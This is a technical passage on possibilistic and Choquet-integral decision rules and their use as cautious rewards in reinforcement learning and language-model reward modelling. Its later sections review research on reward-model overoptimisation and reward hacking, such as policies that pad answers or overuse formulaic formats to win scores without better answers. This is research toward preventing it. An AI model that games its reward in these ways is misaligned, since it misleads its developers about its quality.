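All these planners must be given the transition possibilities. Sabbadin (2001), in *Towards possibilistic reinforcement learning algorithms*, proposed algorithms that learn a possibilistic model of the task while solving the task by dynamic programming. The rewards in this framework are qualitative, or combine over time by a minimum instead of a sum. According to Ben Amor and colleagues, one such learning method builds an approximate model by simulating trajectories with randomly chosen actions.

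They also warn that simulation may not be able to estimate possibilities the way it estimates probabilities. If a transition occurs 30 times in 1,000 simulated attempts, its probability is about 3%, but the count alone does not determine the transition's place on an ordinal scale. They suggest that experts supply the possibility degrees by comparing gambles, or by grading a small sample of simulated cases when a full set would cost too much. A developer could also convert the estimated probabilities with the probability-to-possibility transform described earlier. The results would be upper bounds on probabilities, but the trajectory formula does not preserve these bounds over many steps.

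Reinforcement learning usually estimates a value by averaging many samples, so that random errors tend to cancel out. But a pessimistic value can depend on a single bad state that is plausible but rarely occurs. If the samples lack that state, the estimate will be too high, and adding more samples that also lack it will not correct the error.

Lexicographic learning would be harder still, because the comparison needs information about many trajectories. In 2018 Ben Amor and colleagues left it for future work, envisaging algorithms that would use observed transitions, with their degrees of possibility and satisfaction, to find an approximate policy without examining every trajectory.

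### Which criteria allow backward planning

Working backwards is fast because the planner can settle each later decision before considering the earlier ones. Fargier and colleagues studied when this method is valid, using decision trees that show every possible sequence of choices and chance events. The criterion must satisfy weak monotonicity, which means that if one gamble is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first inside a larger gamble must not make the larger gamble worse.

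The pessimistic and optimistic criteria satisfy this condition, so a planner can find an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The same is true of Giang and Shenoy's pairs and of the possibilistic lifting rules, which compare how likely each action is to do at least as well as the other. The full lexicographic rules also take polynomial time in a tree. However, the tree for a Markov decision process can be exponentially larger than the process, so Ben Amor and colleagues had to trim their tables.

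Choquet integrals based on possibility or necessity, which average numerical rewards, do not satisfy the condition. Fargier and colleagues give this example for the necessity version. Two gambles, L and L′, have these degrees of possibility:

| Gamble | Reward 0 | Middle reward | Reward 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.5 for a reward of 0.51 | 1 | 0.653 |
| L′ | 0.1 | 0.6 for a reward of 0.50 | 1 | 0.650 |
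| L within the larger gamble | 0.2 | 0.5 for a reward of 0.51 | 1 | 0.653 |
| L′ within the larger gamble | 0.1 | 0.55 for a reward of 0.50 | 1 | 0.675 |

On its own, L is slightly better than L′. The larger gamble leads to the chosen option with possibility 0.55, and otherwise to an almost certain reward of 1. This caps the possibility of the middle reward at 0.55, which raises the value of L′ but leaves L unchanged. A planner working backwards would therefore discard L′, even though it is the better choice for the whole problem.

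Fargier and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy under either of these Choquet integrals is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, so a planner may have to compare a number of strategies that grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Computing the value of any one strategy is still easy, so the result makes no practical difference to a language model that chooses between a few complete answers. For an agent that must plan many steps ahead, it is a reason to prefer the ordinal criteria or accept an approximate solution.

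## Averaging over a fuzzy range instead of ranking its levels

Choquet integrals make planning over many steps harder, but they use information that the ordinal criteria discard. If the developer has numerical rewards, and degrees of possibility that are upper bounds on probabilities, the developer can average over a fuzzy range, and an answer's good outcomes can partly make up for its bad ones.

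### The lower expectation

The French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced his integral in 1953. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a capacity μ, it is

∫₀¹ μ(reward ≥ λ) dλ.

The Choquet integral is the area under μ(reward ≥ λ) as a function of λ, and it equals the ordinary expected reward if μ is a probability measure. The Sugeno integral is the level at which the same function meets λ.

B's reward is certain to degree 0.8 to be at least 0.2, to degree 0.4 to be at least 0.8, and to degree 0 to be 1. With necessity as the capacity, the area is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

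Measuring the same area sideways gives a formula in terms of level cuts. The reward is at least λ with necessity 1 − α or more exactly when no reward below λ has possibility above α. Apart from the boundary case, this means that λ is no higher than the lowest reward in the cut at α. So the integral is

∫₀¹ (lowest reward in the cut at α) dα.

This is the lower expectation, a term that *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) credits to Dempster's 1967 work. The upper expectation uses the highest reward in each cut instead. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) describes the upper expectation as an average of worst cases over plausibility levels, because there the values are losses, and the highest loss is the worst.

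For a triangular range (a, b, c), the lower end of the cut at α is a + α(b − a), and its average over all levels is (a + b)/2. The upper expectation is (b + c)/2.

The lower expectation is also the smallest expected reward among all probability distributions compatible with the range. The proof has two steps:

1. Under a compatible distribution P, the probability that the reward is at least λ is never below the necessity of the same event. The area under P's function is therefore at least as large, so no compatible distribution has a lower mean.
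2. One compatible distribution reaches the bound. Draw α at random between 0 and 1 and take the lowest reward in the cut at α. The result lies in the cut at any given level α₀ whenever α ≥ α₀, which has probability 1 − α₀. By a characterisation that Raner cites, a distribution is compatible exactly when it gives every cut at level α a probability of at least 1 − α.

For B, this worst distribution gives a reward of 0.8 with probability 0.4, 0.2 with probability 0.4, and 0 with probability 0.2. Its mean is 0.40, as before.

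For lower probabilities in general, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) states only that the Choquet integral is a lower bound on the worst-case expectation. For necessity measures the two are equal, so the developer doesn't have to search through the compatible distributions.

### Credit for a better best case

| Answer | U_pes | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
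| A | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For A, cuts above level 0.4 contain only a reward of 0.6, and lower cuts also contain a reward of 0.4, so its lower expectation is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The lower expectation ranks the three answers the same way the pessimistic criterion does, including the tie between B and C.

Now suppose the developer learns that B's reward cannot be 0.8, which leaves 1 as the only fully plausible reward. B's lower expectation rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, so B now ranks above C by this measure. B's pessimistic value stays at 0.4.

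The lower expectation is still a cautious rule. Fargier and colleagues proved that adding a possible outcome never raises it unless the new outcome is better than all the existing ones. The upper expectation can rise without a better outcome. In their example, on a scale from 0 to 9, a gamble's upper expectation rises from 5.5 to 8 when rewards of 4 and 7 become possible, although a reward of 9 was already possible.

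The two pessimistic values cannot drift arbitrarily far apart when rewards and possibilities both run from 0 to 1. Write v for U_pes. For λ below v, the certainty that the reward is at least λ lies between v and 1, and for λ above v it lies between 0 and v. The area is therefore at least v² and at most v + v(1 − v). When v = 0.4 the limits are 0.16 and 0.64, and simple ranges reach both:

- A reward of 0.4 that is fully possible, with a reward of 0 possible to degree 0.6, has a lower expectation of 0.16.
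- A reward of 1 that is fully possible, with a reward of 0.4 possible to degree 0.6, has a lower expectation of 0.64.

The pessimistic criterion ranks these two answers equally, although the second is never worse than the first and is usually much better. The gap between the two rules is at most v(1 − v), so it never exceeds 0.25.

Averaging also changes the ranking of some triangular ranges. The pessimistic criterion put the narrow range (0.55, 0.6, 0.65) slightly above the wide range (0.3, 0.9, 1). Their lower expectations are 0.575 and 0.6, so the wide range now ranks higher. Answer P still ranks above the overrated answer Q, with a lower expectation of 0.65 compared with 0.625. But for a symmetric triangle with half-width w, the lower expectation is b − w/2, so the rule again ranks equally wide ranges by b alone.

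Averaging has its clearest advantage when scores have no natural zero. Answer D had a known score of 1, and answer E had a score of 3 with possibility 1 or −2 with possibility 0.6. The pessimist's choice between them depended on an arbitrary reference answer. E's lower expectation is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0, so D leads by 1. Subtracting 1.5 from every score lowers both values by 1.5, so D still leads by 1. Such a constant also cancels out of the KL-regularised policy if it is the same under every candidate reward function.

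### What calibration adds

Martin, Prim and Williams (2021), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, recommend choosing the action with the smallest upper expected loss. If the loss is the negative of the reward, this is the action with the highest lower expected reward. They argue that the range gives no grounds for treating one compatible distribution as more likely than another, so a guarantee must cover all of them.

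A developer could soften the rule by using a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations, a version of Hurwicz's rule. In the example, B then ranks above A unless the lower expectation gets a weight above about 0.73. Martin and colleagues see no justification for giving the lower expectation any weight below 1.

They also proved that if the possibility distribution is calibrated, the method will rarely rate an action as good when an observer with partial knowledge of the truth would rate it as poor. A developer wants something close to this from a cautious reward, since overoptimisation favours answers that look better than they are. However, the theorem covers data sampled under a correct statistical model, and the answers a policy finds by searching for high scores are not a random sample.

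Martin and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets, each with 15 trials and a true success rate of 0.6. One decision-maker accepted an action in return for a payment equal to its expected loss under a standard Bayesian posterior, and another charged the upper expected loss. After the actual loss was subtracted, the first was down by 0.0025 on average and the second was up by 0.0069. The second did better because it charged more. The first decision-maker's small loss is a result for one success rate, and the Bayesian price breaks even when averaged over the uniform prior behind that posterior.

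### Exponential risk aversion with a supremum

The lower expectation averages over levels. A second numerical rule comes from the probabilistic side. Hahami and colleagues replace an uncertain reward with −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which gives extra weight to low rewards. The natural counterpart in possibility theory replaces the average with a supremum weighted by π:

−β log sup over r of [π(r) · exp(−r/β)] = inf over r of [r − β log π(r)].

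The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns the supremum into an infimum. Each reward r is increased by −β log π(r), which is zero for a fully possible reward and infinite for an excluded one. U_pes instead raises implausible rewards to a floor.

With β = 0.5, B's four rewards count as 1, 0.8, 0.2 + 0.255 and 0 + 0.805. The lowest is 0.455.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
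| 0.1 | 0.492 | 0.161 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.302 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.455 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.711 | 0.400 |

B overtakes C at a β of about 0.39 and A at about 0.78. As β approaches 0, the surcharges vanish and the rule becomes Wald's maximin over every reward that isn't excluded. For very large β, only the fully possible rewards matter, and B is worth 0.8. If the developer uses the same β for the KL penalty, strengthening the penalty for leaving the reference policy also makes the rule less cautious about the reward.

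When the degrees of possibility come from the training loss, −log π(R) is the excess loss of reward function R, so an action's value is the minimum over R of R(a) + β × (excess loss of R). In the example with three candidate functions, actions a and b both had a pessimistic value of 0.3, although a was better under every function. With β = 0.5, the infimum formula gives a 0.478 and b 0.378. The lower expectation also separates them, giving a 0.39 and b 0.25.

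Three versions of answer B show how the rules differ:

| Version of B | U_pes | Lower expectation | Infimum formula, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.455 |
| Reward of 0.8 excluded | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.455 |
| Reward of 0.2 lowered to 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.255 |

Both numerical rules change when the bad outcome becomes worse, but U_pes does not. Only the lower expectation increases when the best case improves. Like the other two rules, the infimum formula leaves answers F and G tied at 0.2.

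The infimum formula belongs to a family already known in financial mathematics. Zapata (2022), in *Maxitive monetary risk measures*, studies rules that assign a number to an uncertain loss. A larger loss must never get a smaller number, and adding a constant to the loss must add the same constant to the number. A rule is maxitive if, when two losses are combined by taking the larger one in every state, the combination gets the larger of their two numbers. Zapata proved that, given a continuity condition, the maxitive rules for bounded losses are exactly those that subtract a penalty from the loss in each state and take the highest result. With the negative of the reward as the loss and −β log π as the penalty, this is the infimum formula with its sign reversed.

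So a developer who wants a maxitive rule that respects constant shifts has little choice about its form. But the theorem doesn't determine the penalty, and the logarithm is one of many options. The theorem doesn't cover U_pes, because raising every reward by 0.1 need not raise U_pes by 0.1. Zapata remarks that large profits in some states don't compensate for losses in others, which explains the second row of the table.

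The probabilistic rule turns into this one in a limit. *Large deviations built on max-stability* (Kupper and Zapata, 2019) connects maxitive rules with the theory of probabilities that shrink exponentially. In the example, if each of B's rewards has a probability proportional to π(r)ⁿ and β is set to 0.5/n, the exponential average is 0.546 for n = 1, 0.490 for n = 10 and 0.459 for n = 100, and it tends to 0.455. As n grows, differences in plausibility become so large that one term dominates the sum. The infimum formula therefore suits a developer who thinks in orders of magnitude, but it does not account for many moderately plausible bad outcomes adding up.

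### The maxitive Donsker–Varadhan formula

Hahami and colleagues' rule has a second reading as a game. An adversary replaces the developer's distribution over rewards with a worse one and pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The identity behind this reading is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Singh and colleagues proved a maxitive version, which holds for any real-valued function ℓ and any possibility distribution π that is positive everywhere. Setting ℓ = r/β and multiplying by −β gives

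inf over r of [r − β log π(r)]

= inf over g of sup over r of [r + β log(g(r)/π(r))]

= sup over g of inf over r of [r + β log(g(r)/π(r))],

where g ranges over all possibility distributions. If π excludes some rewards, the formula applies to the rest.

The central solution g* is π(r) · exp(−r/β), rescaled so that its highest degree is 1. For answer B with β = 0.5, g* gives the rewards 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 the degrees 0.34, 0.50, 1 and 0.50, so the bad reward of 0.2 becomes the most plausible. Under g*, the bracket equals 0.455 for all four rewards, which matches the table.

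The probabilistic formula has exactly one optimal distribution, but Singh and colleagues show that in the maxitive formula, every possibility distribution at or below g* solves the first problem and every one at or above g* solves the second. Total ignorance, which assigns degree 1 everywhere, therefore always solves the second problem, whose bracket is r − β log π(r).

The theorem confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether the value is a good reward to train on. Singh and colleagues use ℓ for a training loss and π for prior information about a network's parameters. They derived new training rules for neural networks from the formula and tested them on image classification. Using the formula to choose between answers applies their result to a different problem.

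### Choquet integrals in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers have used a Choquet integral to train agents, though for another kind of uncertainty. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, work on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. They want the agent to cope when sensors, motors or the physics of the task differ from what it has learned to expect. The method adds four steps to an existing algorithm:

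1. It perturbs the current state with random noise at several increasing strengths, usually ten or fifteen, and averages the value estimates from five samples at each strength.
2. A small neural network reads the state and gives each strength a weight.
3. A formula extends the weights to sets of strengths: m(A ∪ B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ · m(A) · m(B) for sets with no overlap. A positive λ makes a combination weigh more than its parts.
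4. A Choquet integral combines the value estimates into one target for training.

Wan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to optimising against the worst case in a set of possible dynamics. The measure m must be convex, and its compatible distributions must all lie within that set and include the set's worst cases. The training procedure doesn't enforce these conditions, because it fits the weights to observed returns.

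The formulas in the main text reduce the Choquet integral to a plain weighted average. The weights are computed with a softmax, so they add up to 1. The equation for λ then has only one admissible solution, λ = 0, which makes the measure an ordinary probability. The appendix instead mentions a sigmoid, which would allow other values of λ. But if the weights add up to more than 1, λ is negative, and the theorem requires it to be zero or positive.

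Wan and colleagues added the method to three safe-learning algorithms (PPOL, CUP and CPPO) and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated quadrotor. Each task had a stabilising and a tracking version, with noise in the observations, the actions or the dynamics. These are four of the 36 comparisons, where risk is the proportion of constraint violations:

| Task and disturbance | Algorithm | Return, without and with Fuz-RL | Risk, without and with Fuz-RL |
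|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing, actions | CUP | 42 and 87 | 0.30 and 0.23 |
| Cart-pole tracking, observations | PPOL | 70 and 91 | 0.35 and 0.38 |
| Quadrotor tracking, observations | CPPO | 152 and 168 | 0.77 and 0.47 |
| Quadrotor tracking, observations | PPOL | 218 and 200 | 0.48 and 0.28 |

Across all 36 comparisons, the return rose in 31, and the risk fell in 29 and stayed level in five. (The paper's summary gives 88.9% for return and 94.9% for safety, slightly higher than these counts.) Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Fuz-RL versions had a higher return than RAMU, an earlier robust method, in 83.3% of comparisons, but a lower risk in only 52.8%. Results were best with five to fifteen noise strengths, and worse with one or 25.

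These results support training on several levels of noise. They are weaker evidence for the Choquet integral, because the ablation varied the number of levels and did not replace the integral with a simple average. They are not evidence about uncertain rewards, because the fuzzy measure in Fuz-RL weights sets of disturbance levels and the reward is a known function of the tracking error. Wan and colleagues also report that the method scales poorly to states with many dimensions, which would be an obstacle to using it with language models.

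### Numbers that a ranking cannot supply

Fargier and colleagues state explicitly that Choquet integrals need a numerical interpretation of both possibility and utility. In the running example, squaring every reward keeps the order of the rewards and leaves A just ahead of B, with lower expectations of 0.280 and 0.272. Cubing them also keeps the order, but puts B ahead by 0.208 to 0.155. If 0.6 means only "better than 0.4", there is no reason to prefer any one of these results to the others.

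The exact degrees of possibility matter as much. Suppose the degrees for A and B were relative likelihoods, and the developer uses the approximation mentioned earlier to convert them into calibrated degrees. The original degrees of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become about 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07. A's lower expectation rises to 0.56 and B's to 0.60, so the developer now chooses B, even though the degrees are still in the same order.

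In the infimum formula, squaring every degree of possibility doubles every surcharge, just as doubling β would. The developer therefore needs only the ratios between the logarithms of the degrees, and β sets their overall scale. But β also determines how much reward a given drop in plausibility is worth, so the developer still has to put plausibility and reward on a common scale by choosing one number. The lower expectation avoids that problem because it uses degrees of possibility as weights and never compares them with rewards.

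Some sources can supply suitable numbers. Calibrated confidence intervals give degrees that bound probabilities, and differences between Bradley–Terry–Luce scores are log-odds if annotators choose according to that model. Verbal grades supply neither, so the numbers depend on the designer's choices. A designer can turn "slightly better" into the triangle (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), as Pan and colleagues did, and compute a lower expectation of 0.65, but a different, equally reasonable triangle would have given a different figure.

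## Conservative training with probabilistic reward models, and where the ordinal criteria do not fit

Studies of conservative training for language models have mostly used averages and variances instead of rankings. Developers train several reward models, or one that outputs both a score and a spread, and lower the reward of answers whose scores look unreliable. One of these methods is a special case of the pessimistic criterion, but the others use numerical information that an ordinal rule ignores.

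### Combining the scores of five reward models

Suppose five reward models score two answers that resemble the earlier A and B.

| Answer | Scores of the five models | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning such scores into an effective reward. The ensemble mean is higher for B, and the ensemble minimum is higher for A. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which gives 0.6 − 0.02λ for A and 0.8 − 0.12λ for B. These are equal at λ = 2, and A scores higher for any larger λ.

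A lower confidence bound instead subtracts z standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the choice switches from B to A at a z of about 0.98. Doubling every score leaves that threshold unchanged but halves the threshold for λ, because the variance quadruples while the means double. A developer who rescales the rewards therefore has to retune λ but not z.

A variance estimated from only five models is imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at about 71%. Each variance in the table is the sum of squared deviations divided by four, which is the divisor they use. Dividing by five, as Coste and colleagues do, moves the threshold for λ to 2.5. At z = 1 it also changes the winner. A leads by 0.459 to 0.454 when the divisor is four, but B leads by 0.490 to 0.474 when it is five.

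### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Let p be the developer's probability distribution over the reward of one answer.

1. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but must pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach, where the total is the average of r under Q plus that payment.
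2. Let M be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / M. Rearranging gives r = −β log[Q*(r)/p(r)] − β log M.
3. Putting this expression for r into the total turns it into β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log M.
4. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The lowest total is therefore −β log M, or −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For answer B with β = 0.25, the adversary raises the weight of the fifth model, which gives the score of 0.2, from 20% to 82%. The effective reward is then 0.554.

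The formula expands into a series that starts with μ − σ²/(2β), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. The later terms depend on skewness and other features of the distribution's shape. They vanish if p is normal, which makes the variance penalty exact with λ = 1/(2β). The result approaches μ as β grows, because every other term shrinks to zero, and approaches the minimum as β approaches 0. With K equally weighted models, the result is never more than β log K above the lowest score.

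| β | A, exact | B, exact | A, variance penalty | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.590 | 0.740 |
| 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.682 | 0.580 | 0.680 |
| 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.361 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.280 | 0.400 | −0.400 |

The exact formula switches from B to A at a β of about 0.27, close to the variance penalty's switch at 0.25. At β = 0.05 the variance penalty gives B a reward of −0.4, although no model scores B below 0.2. Hahami and colleagues point out this defect but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of the later terms and a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small.

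They also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], by averaging the weight exp(r/β) over the uncertain reward, as a Bayesian would. This raises the value of uncertain answers above their mean reward. With β = 0.5, for example, B's value is 0.87, while its mean is 0.8. A developer who puts a distribution on the reward and applies Bayes' rule in this way therefore makes training more optimistic.

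### Where the pessimistic criterion agrees

If every reward model is fully plausible, every floor in the pessimistic criterion is 0, so U_pes equals the ensemble minimum. The lower expectation and the possibilistic infimum formula also equal that minimum. Experiments with the ensemble minimum are therefore the closest existing evidence about all three rules, though only for the case where plausibility does not distinguish between the models.

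The rules can give different results when some models are less plausible than others. Suppose the fifth model fits the training data worse and has possibility 0.3. Its floor is then 0.7, so U_pes is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the pessimist chooses B. No experiment seems to have weighted ensemble members this way. The models in most ensembles differ only in their random seeds, so a developer has little reason to trust one less than another.

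### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five reward models, with a much larger reward model as the gold standard. In one version of the experiment they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They tested two ways of optimising:

- In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation. The mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model.
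- In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did. With a single reward model the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. For each of three tasks and each model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but in the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs were more robust than ensembles whose members shared one.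 In all of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the members shared a pretraining run.

No ensemble eliminated the problem. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All members of the ensemble made the same mistake, so comparing their scores did not reveal it.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum performs poorly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it uses only the lowest score. A second problem is that the level of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. If one model scores every answer to a prompt five points higher than the others do, it will almost never supply the minimum, so the ensemble effectively loses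 a member. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" unless training fixes these levels, which they did by penalising scores far from zero.

A later comparison found only small differences between the ensemble rules. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy and had GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Before PPO training, the policy won 14.6% of the comparisons.

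| Reward | Best win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Probabilistic reward model | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but barely raised the peak. The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method. Their model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. They measure uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract a multiple of this overlap from the mean to get the effective reward. A multiple of 10 worked well, but with a multiple of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

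The overlap measure rose on unfamiliar material such as legal questions. It also rose as Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, up to half of them. The measure therefore does not distinguish ignorance from disagreement between people.

### Penalties and intervals during training

A method can use reward uncertainty to adjust the penalty for leaving the reference policy, rather than the reward itself. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies each answer's penalty by the variance of its reward, so the policy can move further towards answers whose rewards have low variance. In the earlier three-action example, this cuts the chance of doing worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

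For each of seven pairs of language model and reward model, they then trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new penalty. The average true reward was statistically the same under both methods, but the new penalty made the results more consistent. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral-7B, that share fell from 36% to 7% with one reward model but only from 48% to 41% with another.

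Six of the seven pairs used another language model as the judge, which returned an interval for each answer, meant to show how much a diverse population would disagree. Banerjee and colleagues drew the training reward uniformly from this interval and defined the true reward as its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero by design, so these six tests provide little evidence about rewards that are systematically too high.

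*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibrated intervals. It targets group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours an answer. In the paper's example, a padded answer gets a spurious score of 20 while a good, brief one gets 8. With a group average of 9, the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

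Their reward model predicts quantiles of the reward. They join neighbouring quantiles into the shortest available interval, and use held-out data to choose how many to join so that the interval contains the true reward at least 90% of the time. A wide interval shrinks the advantage towards zero. This also softens the penalty on an answer with a low but unreliable score, so the method is not strictly pessimistic.

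The method has not yet been shown to improve policies. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but its experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts held-out ratings. On the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals, the model explained a larger share of the variance than the best rival on all three datasets (0.543 against 0.527, 0.794 against 0.770, and 0.985 against 0.955). Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work and warn that a severe shift in the distribution of answers during training may make the intervals unreliable.

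Calibrating these intervals at several confidence levels would give the fuzzy range that the possibilistic rules need, but nobody appears to have tried it.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a related penalty to answers whose representations inside the reward model are outliers compared with those of the fine-tuned model's answers. It proves that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation space.

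### Pessimistic selection and preference optimisation

Best-of-n sampling needs only a ranking of finished answers, so it suits cautious rules well. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, choose the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best available answer shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of human comparisons. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons cover the best answers well, though they need not cover every possible answer.

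They fitted a reward model to about 42,000 comparisons and selected from up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, with a separate reward model as the gold standard.

| Candidates per prompt | Gold score, ordinary selection | Gold score, pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism helped at every size, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across this and three other versions of best-of-n, it helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. But it did not prevent overoptimisation. Both columns fall by about 17% between 40 and 128 candidates, so stopping the search at 40 would have helped far more than pessimism did.

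Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the ensemble minimum without training a reward model. They split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each, using a cautious form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each policy implies a reward, β · log[p(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)] plus a constant for the prompt, which follows from the closed form of the KL-regularised policy. Once the constants are set to a common value across policies, the policy that gives an answer the lowest probability also gives it the lowest implied reward. The combined system therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns.

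Suppose three policies give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, and their constants are equal. The answer's combined weight is the lowest of these, 0.01, so a low probability from one policy is enough to make the answer rare. To sample from the combination, the system draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's lowest weight divided by its weight under that policy. Sampling takes more attempts when the policies disagree.

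For finite sets of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the preference data cover well. Ordinary DPO can fall short of such a policy unless the data also cover all the alternatives. In their experiments, the method consistently improved on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Because the method takes a plain minimum, the theorem supports U_pes when all the implied rewards are fully plausible, but not when their degrees of plausibility differ.

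### When a conservative first stage made hacking worse

One experiment links conservatism to more reward hacking, meaning higher scores without better answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models and measured true performance on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by summing the amounts by which normalised reward exceeded normalised accuracy. This total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

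Conservatism here means staying close to the reference policy, and neither stage used a pessimistic reward, so the experiment does not test the ensemble minimum or U_pes. It is also weak evidence for the paper's own claim, because three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, which contradicts the reported p < 0.05. The penalty in the second stage also rose with β, so the first stage was not the only difference between the runs. For most of the training, the reward was below accuracy on the normalised scale, once by about three million, and the damage measure excludes those periods.

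Sahoo and colleagues say the effect occurs because a high β makes the policy less varied, but all three versions had nearly the same entropy, about 0.81 to 0.82. They also derive in their appendix that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their explanation. The experiment still gives a reason to test each stage of training separately, since a policy that stays close to its reference in one stage can exploit the reward model in the next.

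### Differences and averages of reward

The KL-regularised policy depends on differences between rewards, which an ordinal scale does not define. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, a policy trained on the pessimistic values of the original answers A and B gives A about 7.4 times as often as B. After the squaring that reversed their order earlier, the policy gives B about 1.5 times as often as A. Even a relabelling that keeps the order of the answers can change the policy's probabilities by any factor.

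A developer can avoid this by using U_pes only where a ranking is enough, as in best-of-n sampling or choosing the preferred answer in a pair for DPO. Otherwise, the developer has to justify the numbers as well as the common scale for plausibility and satisfaction.

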